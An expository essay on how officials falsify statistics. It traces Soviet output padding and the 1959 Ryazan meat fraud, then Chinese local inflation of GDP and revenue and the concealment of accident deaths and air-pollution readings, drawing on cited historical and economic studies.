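Suppose true output rises from 100 to 106 and managers add 5 percent in both years. They report 105 and 111.3, so reported growth matches the true 6 percent. If they instead add 8 percent in the second year, they report about 114.5, and growth appears to be 9 percent. If output grows another 6 percent in the third year and padding falls back to 5 percent, reported growth is about 3 percent.

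Western economists needed an assumption like this because they had few other figures to work with. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, similarly thought that official figures overstated output, but doubted that the relative overstatement had grown steadily, except in comparison with the years before central planning. But Gregory Grossman and, later, Stephen Shenfield suspected that managers would lie more when plans were more ambitious.

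Harrison's party files provide the first archival test of the law, and they fit it poorly. The cases cluster around three peaks, one during the war, one in 1952 and the highest in 1960, with almost none in between. The methods also changed. Nearly all the wartime cases involved borrowed output. Hidden reserves, simple fraud and a few joint schemes appeared in the late Stalin years, and by the end of the 1950s joint schemes were the most common method.

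A peak in the files could mean that investigators were looking harder. Harrison argues that a crackdown should bring in more trivial cases and so reduce the average loss. Instead, losses rose by more than 10 percent for each additional case in a year. The commission also admitted in 1961 that it had paid too little attention to warnings about padding in agriculture.

These arguments are reasonable, but Harrison's list of files gives grounds for caution. Eight of the wartime cases, including the tank factory, come from one memorandum that an investigator wrote in July 1944. One official's interest in late deliveries could explain much of the wartime peak and why its cases are so similar. About two thirds of the cases from 1957 to 1961 have memoranda dated 1961, when the scandal over false meat deliveries in Ryazan was already public. Harrison dates each case by when the fraud took place, so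 a rush of complaints after the scandal would appear as a peak in 1960. The scandal is itself good evidence of exceptional fraud around 1960, but the two earlier waves are much less certain.

Harrison attributes the waves to shared false confidence as well as to managers copying one another. Soviet growth was unusually steady in the 1950s, so planners had less reason to doubt good news and managers had less reason to fear that a sudden shortage would expose them. Joint schemes seemed safe to join when neighbouring districts appeared to be getting away with them. But the danger was growing, because districts could not all buy their butter from one another at once, and the empty shops became more obvious as more of them tried. Harrison compares the result to a financial bubble, in which officials traded promises backed by less and less real produce.

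This fits the late 1950s well, but it does not explain the war years, when the economy was unstable. Even for 1960 there is a simpler cause, since Khrushchev had just set meat targets that farms could not meet. Grossman and Shenfield would have predicted a rise in false reporting from that alone, and so would Harrison's own model of the manager who mixes production with deception. The impossible targets gave everyone a reason to start falsifying reports, and copying probably increased the practice and spread particular tricks from district to district.

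Nove's assumption holds reasonably well for long-run growth. Small, habitual padding largely cancels out from one year to the next, borrowed output has to be made up later, and officials were supposed to remove detected frauds from the figures. Published meat statistics do show slightly lower production in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959. Growth figures for a single year are less reliable, because some padding may have escaped correction before publication, and Soviet statisticians never revised published figures.

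## The Ryazan meat campaign of 1959

The fraud that peaked around 1960 grew out of a campaign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched in December 1958 to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. According to Harrison, this meant raising national meat deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Khrushchev wanted one region to lead the way and turned to Ryazan, a farming region of 1.46 million people southeast of Moscow.

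Ryazan got its impossible meat target partly because of its earlier false reports, an extreme case of the ratchet effect. Official figures showed that its milk productivity had tripled between 1953 and 1958, so it looked like a sensible choice to try the same with meat. But local officials had been padding the milk figures for years. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) reconstructs the affair from transcripts of party meetings. At one meeting, an official recalled a June 1954 phone call in which V. P. Zenin, the region's new agriculture secretary, told him to add three days of July's output to June's because the half-year plan was short. Gorlizki calls the tripled milk a mirage, though nobody has measured how much of it was false.

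### From 75,000 tons to 150,000

Ryazan's plan for 1959 was 51,000 tons of meat, slightly more than the 48,400 it had reported for 1958. On 30 December 1958 the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons. Aleksei Larionov, who had run the region as party first secretary since 1948, phoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later Vladimir Mylarshchikov, an official Khrushchev trusted, arrived from Moscow and asked for "three plans", or 150,000 tons, supposedly at Khrushchev's request. Larionov agreed. He announced the new figure on 3 January, and the party newspaper *Pravda* put it on the front page on 9 January.

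According to Sushkov's *К вопросу об ответственности членов высшего руководства СССР* (2003), Khrushchev ordered the promise to be published although some officials doubted that Ryazan could keep it. In February he went to Ryazan to award the region the Order of Lenin, in effect for meat it had yet to produce. After that, a failure would embarrass Khrushchev as well as Larionov.

Ryazan reached its "first plan" almost two months late, and on 1 October it was still 25,000 tons short of the second. It then reported 26,300 tons in ten days, and on 13 October it declared two plans complete.

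On 16 October Khrushchev held a Kremlin reception for women from Ryazan's farms. According to Averkii Aristov's speech to the Ryazan party committee (1961), Khrushchev told them that if they now found they would fall a little short, they should say so honestly and the Central Committee would not condemn them. Aristov, who ran the party's bureau for the Russian republic, used the remark to show that Larionov had been free to tell the truth. But the remark covered only a small shortfall, and Ryazan was about to miss its pledge by tens of thousands of tons. At the same reception Larionov vowed to meet the pledge whatever it took, and Khrushchev replied, "We believe you."

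Larionov then called the region's district secretaries together. One of them later said that Larionov had first won over two loyal colleagues, who promised to fulfil the plan when he called on them. The others followed one by one, and nobody asked them how they would do it. A "meat commission" under Zenin took cattle from farms and households. Its members would phone a district secretary at 11 at night and demand 600 tons by 9 the next morning.

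On 16 December 1959 Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons. Nine days later Larionov received the title of Hero of Socialist Labour, and Khrushchev assured the Central Committee that Larionov would never take on an unrealistic obligation. Larionov had meanwhile committed the region to 200,000 tons for 1960.

### How 60,000 tons became 150,000

A commission from Moscow went through the figures in the autumn of 1960.

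| Source of the reported meat | Tons | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ryazan's own farms | about 60,000 | Real output |
| Purchases from households, markets and other regions | 39,500 | Real meat, but not the farms' own output |
| Cattle "reassigned" to later delivery | 31,200 | Counted early, counted twice or invented |
| Non-goods transactions | 16,800 | Paper sales |
| Total | about 147,500 | |

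Buying agents searched neighbouring regions and even Moscow shops for meat. They spent 237 million rubles, or about 6,000 rubles a ton. The purchases were legal, but the head of the regional government admitted in May 1960 that they added nothing to the country's food supply.

Reassignment began as a reasonable rule, which the Russian republic's government introduced in August 1959. Farms could have thin cattle weighed and counted towards that year's plan, then fatten them and deliver them later. Only the weight the cattle gained afterwards would count towards the next year's plan. Aristov said that the government had approved 10,000 tons for Ryazan, on state farms only. Zenin claimed that Khrushchev had personally approved the full 31,200 tons. Investigators found that farms had counted some animals' weight twice and invented other animals.

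The figures in the table add up to 2,500 tons less than the claimed 150,000, partly because of rounding. Kometchikov (2022), in *Тульское «рязанское дело»*, a study of neighbouring Tula, puts Ryazan's actual meat deliveries at 100,600 tons. Subtracting the purchases leaves 61,100 tons from Ryazan's own farms instead of 60,000, which reduces the gap to 1,400 tons.

The remaining gap of 1,400 tons is likely the difference between 100,600 tons and two plans of 51,000 tons each, or 102,000 tons. Adding the 31,200 tons of reassigned cattle and the 16,800 tons of non-goods transactions to 102,000 gives exactly 150,000. The investigators may therefore have accepted the region's claim of two plans and calculated the 16,800 tons by subtracting the other figures from the total, rather than by counting false receipts. Gorlizki thinks the 16,800 tons is probably too low. The categories also overlap somewhat,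 since officials used false receipts to invent reassigned cattle too.

### One ton of meat in the resale circle

A region could keep half of the meat it delivered above its plan and sell it locally, usually through consumer cooperatives, which ran the village shops. Ryazan's officials used this rule to count the same meat repeatedly:

1. A farm delivers a ton of meat to the state procurement office and gets a receipt. The region counts one ton.
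2. The office sells the ton to the district cooperative, supposedly for villagers to buy.
3. The cooperative sells it back to the farm.
4. The farm delivers it again and gets a second receipt. The region now counts two tons.

Each extra trip around the circle added a ton to the reported total without producing any meat. The meat did not have to move, or even exist, as long as everyone exchanged the right papers. Aristov said that villagers had not bought a single kilogram of it.

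The fraud also inflated the figures for retail trade. At the beginning of 1960, Aleksei Evtiukhin, an instructor in the procurement office of Skopin district, saw the village shops record sales of more than a million rubles and profits of more than 160,000 in three or four days. He asked in writing where the meat was.

### How officials stopped the warnings

Evtiukhin asked this question in two letters on 8 April 1960, one to the party's control commission and one to Khrushchev. Five weeks later the district's first secretary, F. S. Ponomarev, held a meeting of 43 people to discredit him. Thirteen speakers, including farm chairmen and heads of local councils, used confidential details of his past to portray him as a drunkard and a degenerate, and all demanded his expulsion from the party. Ponomarev also helped gather more than 60 signatures on a denial. Evtiukhin became frightened and backed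 down. When the Central Committee later summoned Ponomarev to Moscow, he told it that all the cattle were there.

Aristov also described a denial with about 60 signatures, but placed it in Sapozhok district, so either two districts used the same trick or one account names the wrong place. He asked, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" The signatures were weaker evidence than he thought, because the resale circle already required many people to confirm false papers, and those people had good reason to sign a denial as well.

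Moscow also made the cover-up easy by sending letters of complaint back to the regional party committee to investigate. According to Sushkov, Larionov had the KGB trace people who wrote anonymous letters, and some lost their jobs or their party membership. The head of the regional KGB, S. G. Oleinik, later testified that he had wanted to look into letters from Sasovo district but Larionov had forbidden it. This may be true, but the party had censured Oleinik for hunting down letter writers, so he had a motive to blame Larionov, who was dead by then.

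Professional inspectors from the Ministry of Agriculture also checked 11 state farms in the spring of 1959 and found deception at all of them. Other inspectors noticed that the meat-processing plant had written a very large number of receipts on a single day. They took one to the farm named on it, where the chairman said he had delivered no meat and did not know where the receipt came from. Larionov and two colleagues hurried to Moscow, and the inspection stopped.

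In October the deputy head of the Russian republic's statistical office, N. Rozov, became suspicious of the 26,000 tons that had appeared in under ten days. He sent two officials to Ryazan, but Zenin and Larionov protested until the officials had to leave. When another statistical inspector found irregularities in Sasovo, the district's first secretary, N. N. Kabanov, told Larionov, who had the inspector dismissed.

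Khrushchev had also received a warning by then. On 11 May 1959 four heads of Central Committee departments sent a memorandum to the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, calling the violations in Ryazan especially gross. One of the four, Vladimir Semichastnyi, later recalled that the Central Committee secretary for agriculture was furious with them for discrediting the region, but Khrushchev took the news calmly. The memorandum went no further. Semichastnyi and another signatory later received posts outside Moscow, although Sushkov does not show that the memorandum was the reason. Sushkov concludes that Khrushchev knew how Ryazan was meeting its pledge. Khrushchev certainly had reason to check, but he could not have known the full scale of the violations in May because the false "third plan" was still months away.

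### Ryazan and Kirov

Historians have usually explained the fraud either by coercion, with overbearing leaders forcing it on frightened subordinates, or by ideology, with officials swept up in Khrushchev's promises of plenty. Gorlizki thinks neither explanation is enough, and compares Ryazan with Kirov, a farming region northeast of Moscow. Kirov's first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, also wanted his region to lead the country in meat, and the two regions were rivals for much of 1959.

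| 1959 | Ryazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| Meat reported as delivered (tons) | 150,000 | about 97,000 |
| Purchased meat | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Reassigned cattle | 31,200 | 3,100 |
| Non-goods transactions | 16,800 | under 1,000 |

Kirov bought almost as much meat as Ryazan, since the purchases were legal and carried little risk. The two regions differed greatly in their use of methods that could involve false receipts.

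Pcheliakov was, if anything, harsher than Larionov. In 1954 and 1955 he replaced 40 district first secretaries in a region with 42 districts, and another 42 lost their posts from 1956 to 1959. He also ordered the KGB to tap an official's telephone. In Ryazan, by contrast, 15 of the 18 district secretaries whom Larionov relied on in 1956 were still in office in May 1960. Larionov boasted that no party official under him had been reprimanded in five years.

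Gorlizki argues that these lasting relationships made large-scale fraud possible. A district secretary who organised false receipts had to trust that colleagues would stay silent and that the first secretary would protect him if an inspector came. Officials in Ryazan had built that trust over years of smaller frauds with milk. A secretary in Kirov, by contrast, could expect Pcheliakov to blame him as soon as anything went wrong. When allegations surfaced there in 1960, Pcheliakov blamed his subordinates and urged prosecutors to bring criminal charges in two districts.

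The comparison is strong evidence that coercion is not a complete explanation. Larionov did make threats. Officials recalled him saying that if the region failed, its leaders would hang from hooks in his office ceiling. But these officials were explaining their own conduct to investigators, so they had reason to stress how frightened they were. Ideology explains even less of the difference, because both regions heard the same speeches, though it may help explain why so many regions made impossible pledges.

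Gorlizki's evidence on trust also has weak points. The five districts with the most non-goods transactions all had first secretaries close to Larionov, but ranking districts by tonnage favours the big ones. These transactions made up more than a fifth of the meat from Sasovo and Spassk and 14 percent from Shilovo, but only 8 or 9 percent from Skopin and the district around the city of Ryazan, below the regional average of about 11 percent.

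Gorlizki also cites a secret meeting in September 1960, when seven district secretaries gathered in a wood outside the city to draft an appeal to save Larionov's job. Gorlizki treats this as a sign of personal loyalty, but in Sushkov's account Larionov organised the appeal himself. It failed, according to Sushkov, because several secretaries refused to go to Moscow.

The pressure on the two regions also differed more than it seems. Ryazan had to find a third of its total in the last months of 1959 to keep a promise that Khrushchev had made famous. Kirov did not adopt its least realistic pledge, 180,000 tons, until April 1960, and the scandal broke before the final accounts for that year were due. Larionov also had better protection in Moscow. Aristov had talked Stalin out of dismissing him in 1952 and was still defending him in 1960. Gorlizki counts such ties as part of Larionov's network,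 but a patron who can halt an audit makes fraud safer even if local officials do not trust one another.

Tula is a useful third case because it had similar honours and similar hostility to critics, but far less recorded fraud. It received the Order of Lenin in the same month as Ryazan, officially for its results from 1953 to 1958, and pledged on the same occasion to double its meat output in 1959. In January 1960 its first secretary admitted that the region had met only 73 percent of its pledge for meat sales. Tula's leaders then promised 147,000 tons for 1960 and delivered 62,500. Kometchikov found that they harassed letter writers and had two inspectors removed, much as Larionov did, yet official documents put their false additions at no more than a few hundred tons. Kometchikov does not measure how closely Tula's officials trusted one another, so the case cannot confirm Gorlizki's theory.

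Kometchikov objects to explanations based on the personalities of Khrushchev and Larionov, and stresses that the farms lacked the means to produce so much meat. Tula asked for an extra 17.7 million rubles for livestock buildings and other construction on its state farms, but the ministry offered 5 million. Local leaders pressured people because they had few other means available. Khlevniuk's *The Economy of Illusions* (2011) likewise examines cheating as a way the lower levels of the economy adapted to command planning.

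These explanations are mostly compatible. Impossible targets and scarce resources gave officials across the country a reason to cheat. Trust among Ryazan's officials and Moscow's protection probably explain why they dared to report a total that was nearly one-third reassigned cattle and false sales.

### The collapse

In 1960 Ryazan had to supply meat that it had already reported. Early that summer Larionov wrote to Zenin, worried about 20,000 tons still owed on the reassigned cattle. Farms used part of their new deliveries to cover the old shortfall, but they had already slaughtered much of the stock they needed, including young animals. The campaign killed hundreds of thousands of cattle and left the collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt. From January 1959 to November 1960 the state received 168,000 tons of meat from Ryazan, less than half of the 350,000 that Larionov had pledged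 for the two years.

Other regions had copied Ryazan's promises and some of its methods. Harrison, drawing on Khlevniuk, describes a growing and unsustainable circulation of meat between provinces.

Larionov was by now drinking heavily, and in September 1960 Moscow decided to remove him. He died on 22 September, the day before he was due to be dismissed. Gorlizki and Sushkov both call it suicide, and Sushkov says he shot himself. The Presidium approved an announcement that he had died after a serious illness, and a local newspaper published a medical report of heart failure. A rumour dated the suicide to 10 October, and Harrison's brief summary seems to place it after the scandal became public in January 1961. Both dates are too late, because *Pravda* reported the death on 24 September.

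Sushkov thinks Moscow might have let the affair fade if Larionov had lived. Instead, rumours of his suicide spread through the party, and Khrushchev ordered an investigation. At a closed meeting in early December, Dmitrii Polianskii, a member of the Presidium, said that Ryazan had really supplied 60,000 tons and that "there was no second plan, let alone a third." But a week later Aristov's official account, which went to party secretaries across the country, still claimed that the region had honestly fulfilled two plans. This spared Khrushchev the embarrassment of having celebrated a false result in October.

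The party expelled several of Ryazan's leaders, but nobody there went to court. Investigations in other regions led to the largest purge of regional first secretaries since Stalin's death. Kometchikov counts ten who lost their posts in 1960 and 1961 in Ryazan's part of Russia alone, many of them for padding reports or managing agriculture poorly. Khrushchev sent Aristov to Poland as ambassador. Within months, the decree of May 1961 set a prison term of up to three years for false accounting.

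When the Presidium removed Khrushchev in October 1964, his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, blamed him for the Ryazan affair. Another leader, Mikhail Suslov, recalled that Khrushchev had praised Larionov highly. Sushkov adds that Khrushchev's colleagues had not forgotten how he made Aristov take the blame.

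## How Chinese local officials inflate growth and revenue

Ryazan's leaders had to account for tons of meat, while the leaders of a Chinese county have to account for a growth rate and for revenue. Statisticians calculate the growth rate from the reports of many firms and building projects, so a false number on a form is enough to inflate it. Revenue is harder to falsify because the finance department records it as money comes in. Officials who want to invent revenue usually need some real money to move through an account.

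### From a firm's report to GDP

GDP is the total value added by all producers. Each producer's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the goods and services it bought from others. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, local statisticians survey large firms in industry, services and construction, add estimates for small firms and the self-employed, and take the rest from other departments' records. An industrial firm counts as large if it has annual sales above 20 million yuan.

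Local statistics offices ran the industrial survey until 2012, when large firms began entering their figures directly into an online database under the National Bureau of Statistics. More than 600,000 firms were due to take part at the start, according to Shine's *Power of Internet*. But the local offices still calculated local GDP. Although they are legally branches of the national bureau, local governments fund them and decide which of the offices' staff to promote.

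| Stage | How officials can alter the figure |
|---|---|
| List of large firms | Keep closed, relocated or undersized firms on it |
| Firm's online report | Tell the firm what to enter, or enter it themselves |
| Estimate for small firms | Raise a number that outsiders have little means of checking |
| Investment | Invent projects or exaggerate spending on them |
| County, city or provincial GDP | Work backwards from the target, or count activity that took place elsewhere |

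Investment is the least reliable figure. Local governments report it project by project, without reference to the investing firms' accounts, and Chen and colleagues found no audits and no consequences for misreporting. Because a county's total spending must equal its output in the accounts, statisticians can hide inflated investment by lowering the figure for net exports to the rest of China and the world, which Chen and colleagues found was based on no data. For example, if a county reports output of 100, consumption of 50 and investment of 70, its statisticians can enter net exports of −20 to make the accounts balance.

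The national bureau recalculates GDP from the same surveys, together with economic censuses, customs records and other data, instead of adding up the provincial totals. From 2006 the provinces' combined GDP was about 5 percent higher than the national figure, and the whole difference came from industry. The bureau planned to take over provincial calculations in 2019. That would make it harder for a province to inflate its own total, but would not correct false reports that firms had already filed.

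### Telling firms what to report

In Luliang, a county in the southwestern province of Yunnan, 28 companies reported industrial output of 6.34 billion yuan for 2012. Inspectors initially estimated the real figure at 2.8 billion. According to the BBC's *China says Yunnan county 'faked' economic data*, the companies said that local departments sent back reports that were not inflated, and that false reports helped the companies get bank loans and other favours.

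Other local governments used similar methods. Caixin's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018) reports that Kailu county in Inner Mongolia offered rewards to firms that reported altered data, and that in some places statistics staff filled in the false figures for them. Ji reports in *China anti-corruption probe finds local governments are still ‘fabricating’ economic data* that Mao Youfeng, a deputy head of the national bureau, complained that some companies went along with this pressure in exchange for support.

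In Hengshan county in Hunan, 39 companies reported 4.4 billion yuan of output when the real figure was 580 million, and five in the city of Changsha exaggerated theirs about 80 times over, according to Caixin's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017). Inspectors caught these cases, so they are probably worse than average. A few firms may also have inflated their figures to make up for the shortfall of a whole district.

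Officials in Guanghan, a city of more than 600,000 people in Sichuan, fixed a GDP figure in advance and made towns and industrial estates supply data to match it, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s economic census uncovers more fake data as officials promise ‘zero tolerance’*. Firms falsified their revenue, payroll, depreciation and profits. Statisticians can calculate value added by summing wages, depreciation, profits and production taxes, so all these parts had to fit the chosen total. Guanghan reported that its GDP grew 9 percent in 2018, to 45.1 billion yuan. If it had really grown at the national rate of 6.6 percent, officials would have needed to invent about 1 billion yuan of value added.

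The practice has continued. In November 2026 party investigators reported that Qing county, in Hebei province, had told online retailers to inflate their sales and had forged payment records to support the inflated figures. Four of the five larger firms they sampled had overreported, and the county's online sales for January to August were overstated more than threefold. Cangzhou, the city that oversees the county, had set excessive growth targets and ranked its counties often, but its departments "assessed without checking", according to Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026).

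### Firms and projects that should not count

Officials can also inflate reported output by adding ineligible firms to the survey. Inspectors in Henglan, a town in the southern city of Zhongshan, checked 73 firms that had supposedly produced 8.51 billion yuan of industrial output. They found that 19 had stopped production because they had moved or dissolved, and another 38 were too small to belong in the survey, according to The Hindu's *Fraud fears cloud economic data in China*. Firms were supposed to enter their own figures in the online system so that the data would bypass local officials, but Mingtiandi, a property news site, reported that town officials had entered the figures from their own offices.

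A district in Shanxi province made up 5.04 billion yuan of investment projects. Suning county, also under Cangzhou, used a subtler method to meet its target for attracting investors from other provinces. It told local companies to take on outside shareholders just before each assessment. One shareholder paid in 1,000 yuan for a 0.02 percent stake. The county claimed 17 outside investment projects this way between 2025 and August 2026. Although the shareholders and their payments were real, the projects were not outside investment in any useful sense.

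In 2018 China's legislature reported that 1,195 firms and 2,775 "investment units" had supplied false data since 2017, according to Pan's *Legislature Reports Widespread Fabrication of Official Data*. The number for investment may be larger because investment is easier to falsify, or because inspectors checked more projects than firms.

Double counting can inflate GDP figures even when all the output is real. If a company has its registered office in one city and its factory in another, both cities may claim the factory's output. If the factory adds 100 million yuan of value, the two cities' GDP figures then include a combined 200 million, while the national total should include only 100 million. Binhai, a development zone in the port city of Tianjin, counted all the activity of companies registered there, including business they did elsewhere, although the national bureau had long required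 it to count only activity within the zone. Double counting could therefore account for some of the excess in the provinces' combined GDP.

### Money that goes in a circle

One way local governments inflated their revenue was the "returned tax" scheme, in which a company wrote false invoices, paid tax on the imaginary income and got the money back as a subsidy. If the company paid 500,000 yuan and received 500,000 back, the city recorded 500,000 yuan in tax revenue but had no more money than before. A tax official told Caixin that local tax bureaus used the method widely until May 2016, but that national tax bureaus did not, because their online system for managing invoices was linked to the central government.

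Local officials also used land and public buildings to inflate revenue. In 2017 national auditors accused a district of Changsha of faking the transfer of government buildings to raise its reported revenue by 1.2 billion yuan, the South China Morning Post reported. Auditors later found that fake land sales had inflated local revenue by at least $12 billion in 2022, according to Business Insider's *China's local governments inflated revenue by $12 billion through phony property sales* (2023).

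#### Nanning's 15 plots

The party described one such scheme on 28 June 2026, in a notice that appears in CCTV News' *中央通报政绩观偏差问题，3地被点名* (2026). Nanning, the capital of the southern region of Guangxi, had given three city-owned companies 15 plots of land free of charge, and the companies had already used the land for infrastructure and public projects. In 2024 the city changed the price in the original allocation documents from zero to sums between 840,000 and 500 million yuan, then charged the companies these "allocation fees".

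The companies paid the fees from their own funds. The finance department recorded them as revenue, then returned the money to the companies as compensation for land acquisition. The companies could then use the same money to pay fees again. The table shows these steps for a plot of land with an illustrative price of 100 million yuan.

| Amounts in millions of yuan | Company's cash | City's cash | Recorded revenue |
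|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays the fee | −100 | +100 | +100 |
| City returns it as compensation | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Total after one circuit | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Total after 18 circuits | 0 | 0 | +1,800 |

Nanning put one plot through as many as 18 circuits. The city created a total of 2.83 billion yuan of false revenue for 2024. If each plot had gone through only one circuit, the average fee would have had to be 189 million yuan.

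Nanning's companies had little reason to object to the scheme, because they got their payments back and the city owned them. Ryazan's farms, by contrast, lost money on a similar fraud in which officials circulated meat. Caixin's *Nanning Inflated Fiscal Revenue by $417 Million Through Land-Fee Scheme* (2026) attributes the Nanning scheme to financial strain and pressure to meet targets, after a long property slump had cut the land income that Chinese cities depended on.

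#### Jiuquan's flood channel

The same notice also describes how officials misrepresented a project to get funding. In May 2024, officials in a new district of Jiuquan, in the northwestern province of Gansu, wanted to build a water landscape in a sports park. Money from central government bonds was available for urban pipes and drainage. The officials obtained 55.95 million yuan by calling the footpath a "maintenance road", describing the water supply as pollution treatment, and presenting the landscape as a channel for floodwater.

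Construction finished at the end of 2025. The district had spent 38.16 million yuan of the money on features such as planting islands and viewing platforms, which seriously obstructed the flow of floodwater. The officials obtained the money by lying about what they were building, whereas Nanning's scheme only made the accounts look better.

### Why new leaders admitted old lies

On 17 January 2017 Chen Qiufa, the governor of Liaoning, told the northeastern province's legislature that its cities and counties had falsified their revenue from 2011 to 2014. They overstated it by about 20 percent overall, according to Caixin's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017). In 2014, the worst year, 24 percent of reported revenue did not exist, according to CGTN, a state broadcaster. One county reported 127 percent more revenue than it collected in 2013, according to Capital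 FM's *Red-handed*.

Two more admissions followed in January 2018.

| Place and year | What officials admitted |
|---|---|
| Liaoning, 2011–14 | Revenue overstated by about 20 percent |
| Inner Mongolia, 2016 | 290 billion yuan of industrial output (40 percent of the reported total) and 53 billion yuan of revenue (26 percent) did not exist |
| Binhai, 2016 | GDP cut from 1 trillion yuan to 665.4 billion, or by about a third |

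Binhai's correction reflects both fraud and a change of method, since the zone also stopped counting its companies' activity elsewhere. Tianjin's government claimed that Binhai's exaggeration had not affected the city's GDP. That could be true only if the city calculated its GDP without using Binhai's figure.

Liaoning's new leaders had a clear reason to correct the record. Chen had become governor in 2015, after the years of false reporting, and a vote-buying scandal had since brought down the former party chief and many other officials. Suppose real revenue was 100 and the old leaders reported 120. If a successor collects 102 and reports it honestly, revenue appears to have fallen 15 percent. Correcting the earlier figure shows that it grew 2 percent. Chen partly blamed the inflated base for the province's failure to meet its 2016 targets.

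In the city of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, reported revenue fell by 49.3 percent in 2017, from 27.1 billion yuan to 13.76 billion. Caixin's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018) calculated that the true 2016 figure was about 13 billion, so revenue had actually risen by about 6 percent.

False revenue figures also cost local governments money. Beijing gave Liaoning smaller transfers because the province looked richer than it was, and local governments had to hand over more under the tax-sharing system. One city's party chief estimated the cost at 1,000 yuan per taxpayer a year and said, "Bragging is taxable as well." The South China Morning Post reported that, at the meeting where Inner Mongolia made its admission, the region also confirmed it had halted a 30.5 billion yuan subway in Baotou.

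Liaoning's officials also had fairly little to lose by confessing, since central inspectors had criticised the province's data in 2014 and national auditors had documented the fraud in 2016. The finance ministry condemned the falsification but praised the officials for admitting it, according to Caixin's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). The motives for confessing in Inner Mongolia and Binhai are less certain. Commentators pointed to debt, central investigations and Xi's lower emphasis on growth. These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly outsiders' interpretations.

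### Reasons to report less

Poor localities may understate their revenue in the hope of larger transfers, and a new leader also benefits from a low starting point. Corrections to inflated figures can therefore be too large. Liaoning's revised GDP for 2016 was about 22 percent below the official 2015 figure, while Chen and colleagues estimated from tax data that the 2015 figure was only about 9 percent too high. A recession in the province explains some of the difference, and the estimate may be wrong. In Inner Mongolia, the official cut was about 11 percent, smaller than the 15 percent they estimated, so the two cases do not show that provinces generally overcorrect.

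Firms have their own reason to hide output, which is to avoid tax. Under China's value-added tax, a buyer who can deduct the tax wants an invoice, and the invoice exposes the seller's income. In 2007 construction companies and most service companies could not deduct it, so factories could more easily sell to them off the books. These companies bought about 16 percent of industrial output. Chen and colleagues calculate that hiding all of these sales would have lowered the effective tax rate by 2.7 percentage points, which is an upper limit on this kind of evasion, not a measurement of it. A firm might understate its sales to the tax office while overstating them to the statistics office.

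In the mid-1990s the provinces' combined GDP was 4 to 6 percent below the national figure. Local officials may have understated output more than they exaggerated it, but the gap could also exist because the national bureau covered some activities better.

When money is for work still to be done, officials can do the opposite of the Chelyabinsk tank factory and report finished work as unfinished. In 2024 officials in a district of Baotou knew that 15 housing estates already had new gas pipes, but let companies forge plans for the work and present it as a new project. The district received 39.08 million yuan in central bond money.

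When the target is to reduce something, officials have a reason to report too low a number. Beijing has ordered local governments to clear their "hidden debt", which they owe through companies set up to borrow for them. In December 2024 Xiaoshan, a district of the eastern city of Hangzhou, falsely reported that two such companies had cleared their hidden debt. National auditors checked 142 of these companies across ten provinces and found that nine had left the government's list of indebted companies without meeting the conditions for removal, according to Trivium China (2026). Two of the nine had repaid their hidden debts partly by taking on new ones.

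## How accident and pollution figures are kept under official limits

Lenders still knew what they were owed on Xiaoshan's hidden debts. Chinese officials also have to keep accidental deaths and air pollution under set limits, where they benefit from leaving events out of their reports, and omissions are usually harder to check than fabrications.

An auditor can expose a padded output report by counting the goods. But if a province has 103 accidental deaths and reports 100, checking its list would only confirm those 100. To find the other three, the auditor needs a list from someone else, such as a hospital. The same problem affects any count of harm kept by the party responsible for it, including an AI company's count of its own safety incidents.

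A Soviet director who faked plan results needed the buyer's help, while an official who hides a death needs relatives, colleagues and doctors to keep quiet. Hiding air pollution takes less help, because wind disperses it and residents can't see the difference between a pollution index of 98 and 102.

### Death ceilings

In 2004 China's central government introduced "death ceilings", which limited each province's accidental deaths, with separate ceilings for different kinds of accident. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could be denied promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. They found that in every category many more totals fell just below the ceiling than just above it, a pattern economists call "bunching".

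Better safety alone probably would not produce such a break. Suppose three provinces with ceilings of 100 are heading for 102, 108 and 115 deaths. A safety campaign that prevents 5 percent of deaths brings them to about 97, 103 and 109, so one province is still just over the ceiling. If officials instead hide deaths only where hiding a few is enough to meet the ceiling, 102 becomes 100 and the other two totals stay the same. Repeated across many provinces and years, this leaves a gap in the reported totals just above the ceiling. Fisman and Wang therefore treat the break as suggestive of manipulation.

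Some of the figures just under the limits could be accurate. Officials can watch the total rise during the year, and a province where 99 people have died in coal mines by early December could close the mines until January. But a province cannot close all its roads for a month, so closures do not explain well why the break appears in every category.

Fisman and Wang also found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that tied city officials' promotions to safety. More officials there may have been preventing accidents, or more may have been hiding deaths. Fewer deaths in one year led to a lower ceiling the next, but they found no sign that provinces exaggerated deaths to keep their ceilings high. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors to imagine being the inspector, who can either make things safer or manipulate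 the measure.

### The missing days just above the clean-air limit

In the 2000s Chinese cities reported their own air quality each day as an index from 0 to 500. A day below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) describes how these days counted in the annual assessment of cities from 2006 to 2010. A city with automatic equipment received 20 points for air quality if at least 85 percent of its days were blue-sky days, and none if the share was below 30 percent. Between those shares, each extra blue-sky day added about a tenth of a point. A city could therefore raise its score by cutting a day's index from 102 to 99, but not by cutting it from 160 to 110.

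Officials could do this without altering any readings. The rules required only 12 hours of valid readings to calculate a day's average for PM10, the particles up to 10 micrometres across that caused most of the bad days. Suppose a monitor reads 140 micrograms per cubic metre for 12 hours and 180 for the other 12, so the true average is 160. If officials declare the equipment faulty for nine of the higher hours, the average of the remaining 15 is 148.

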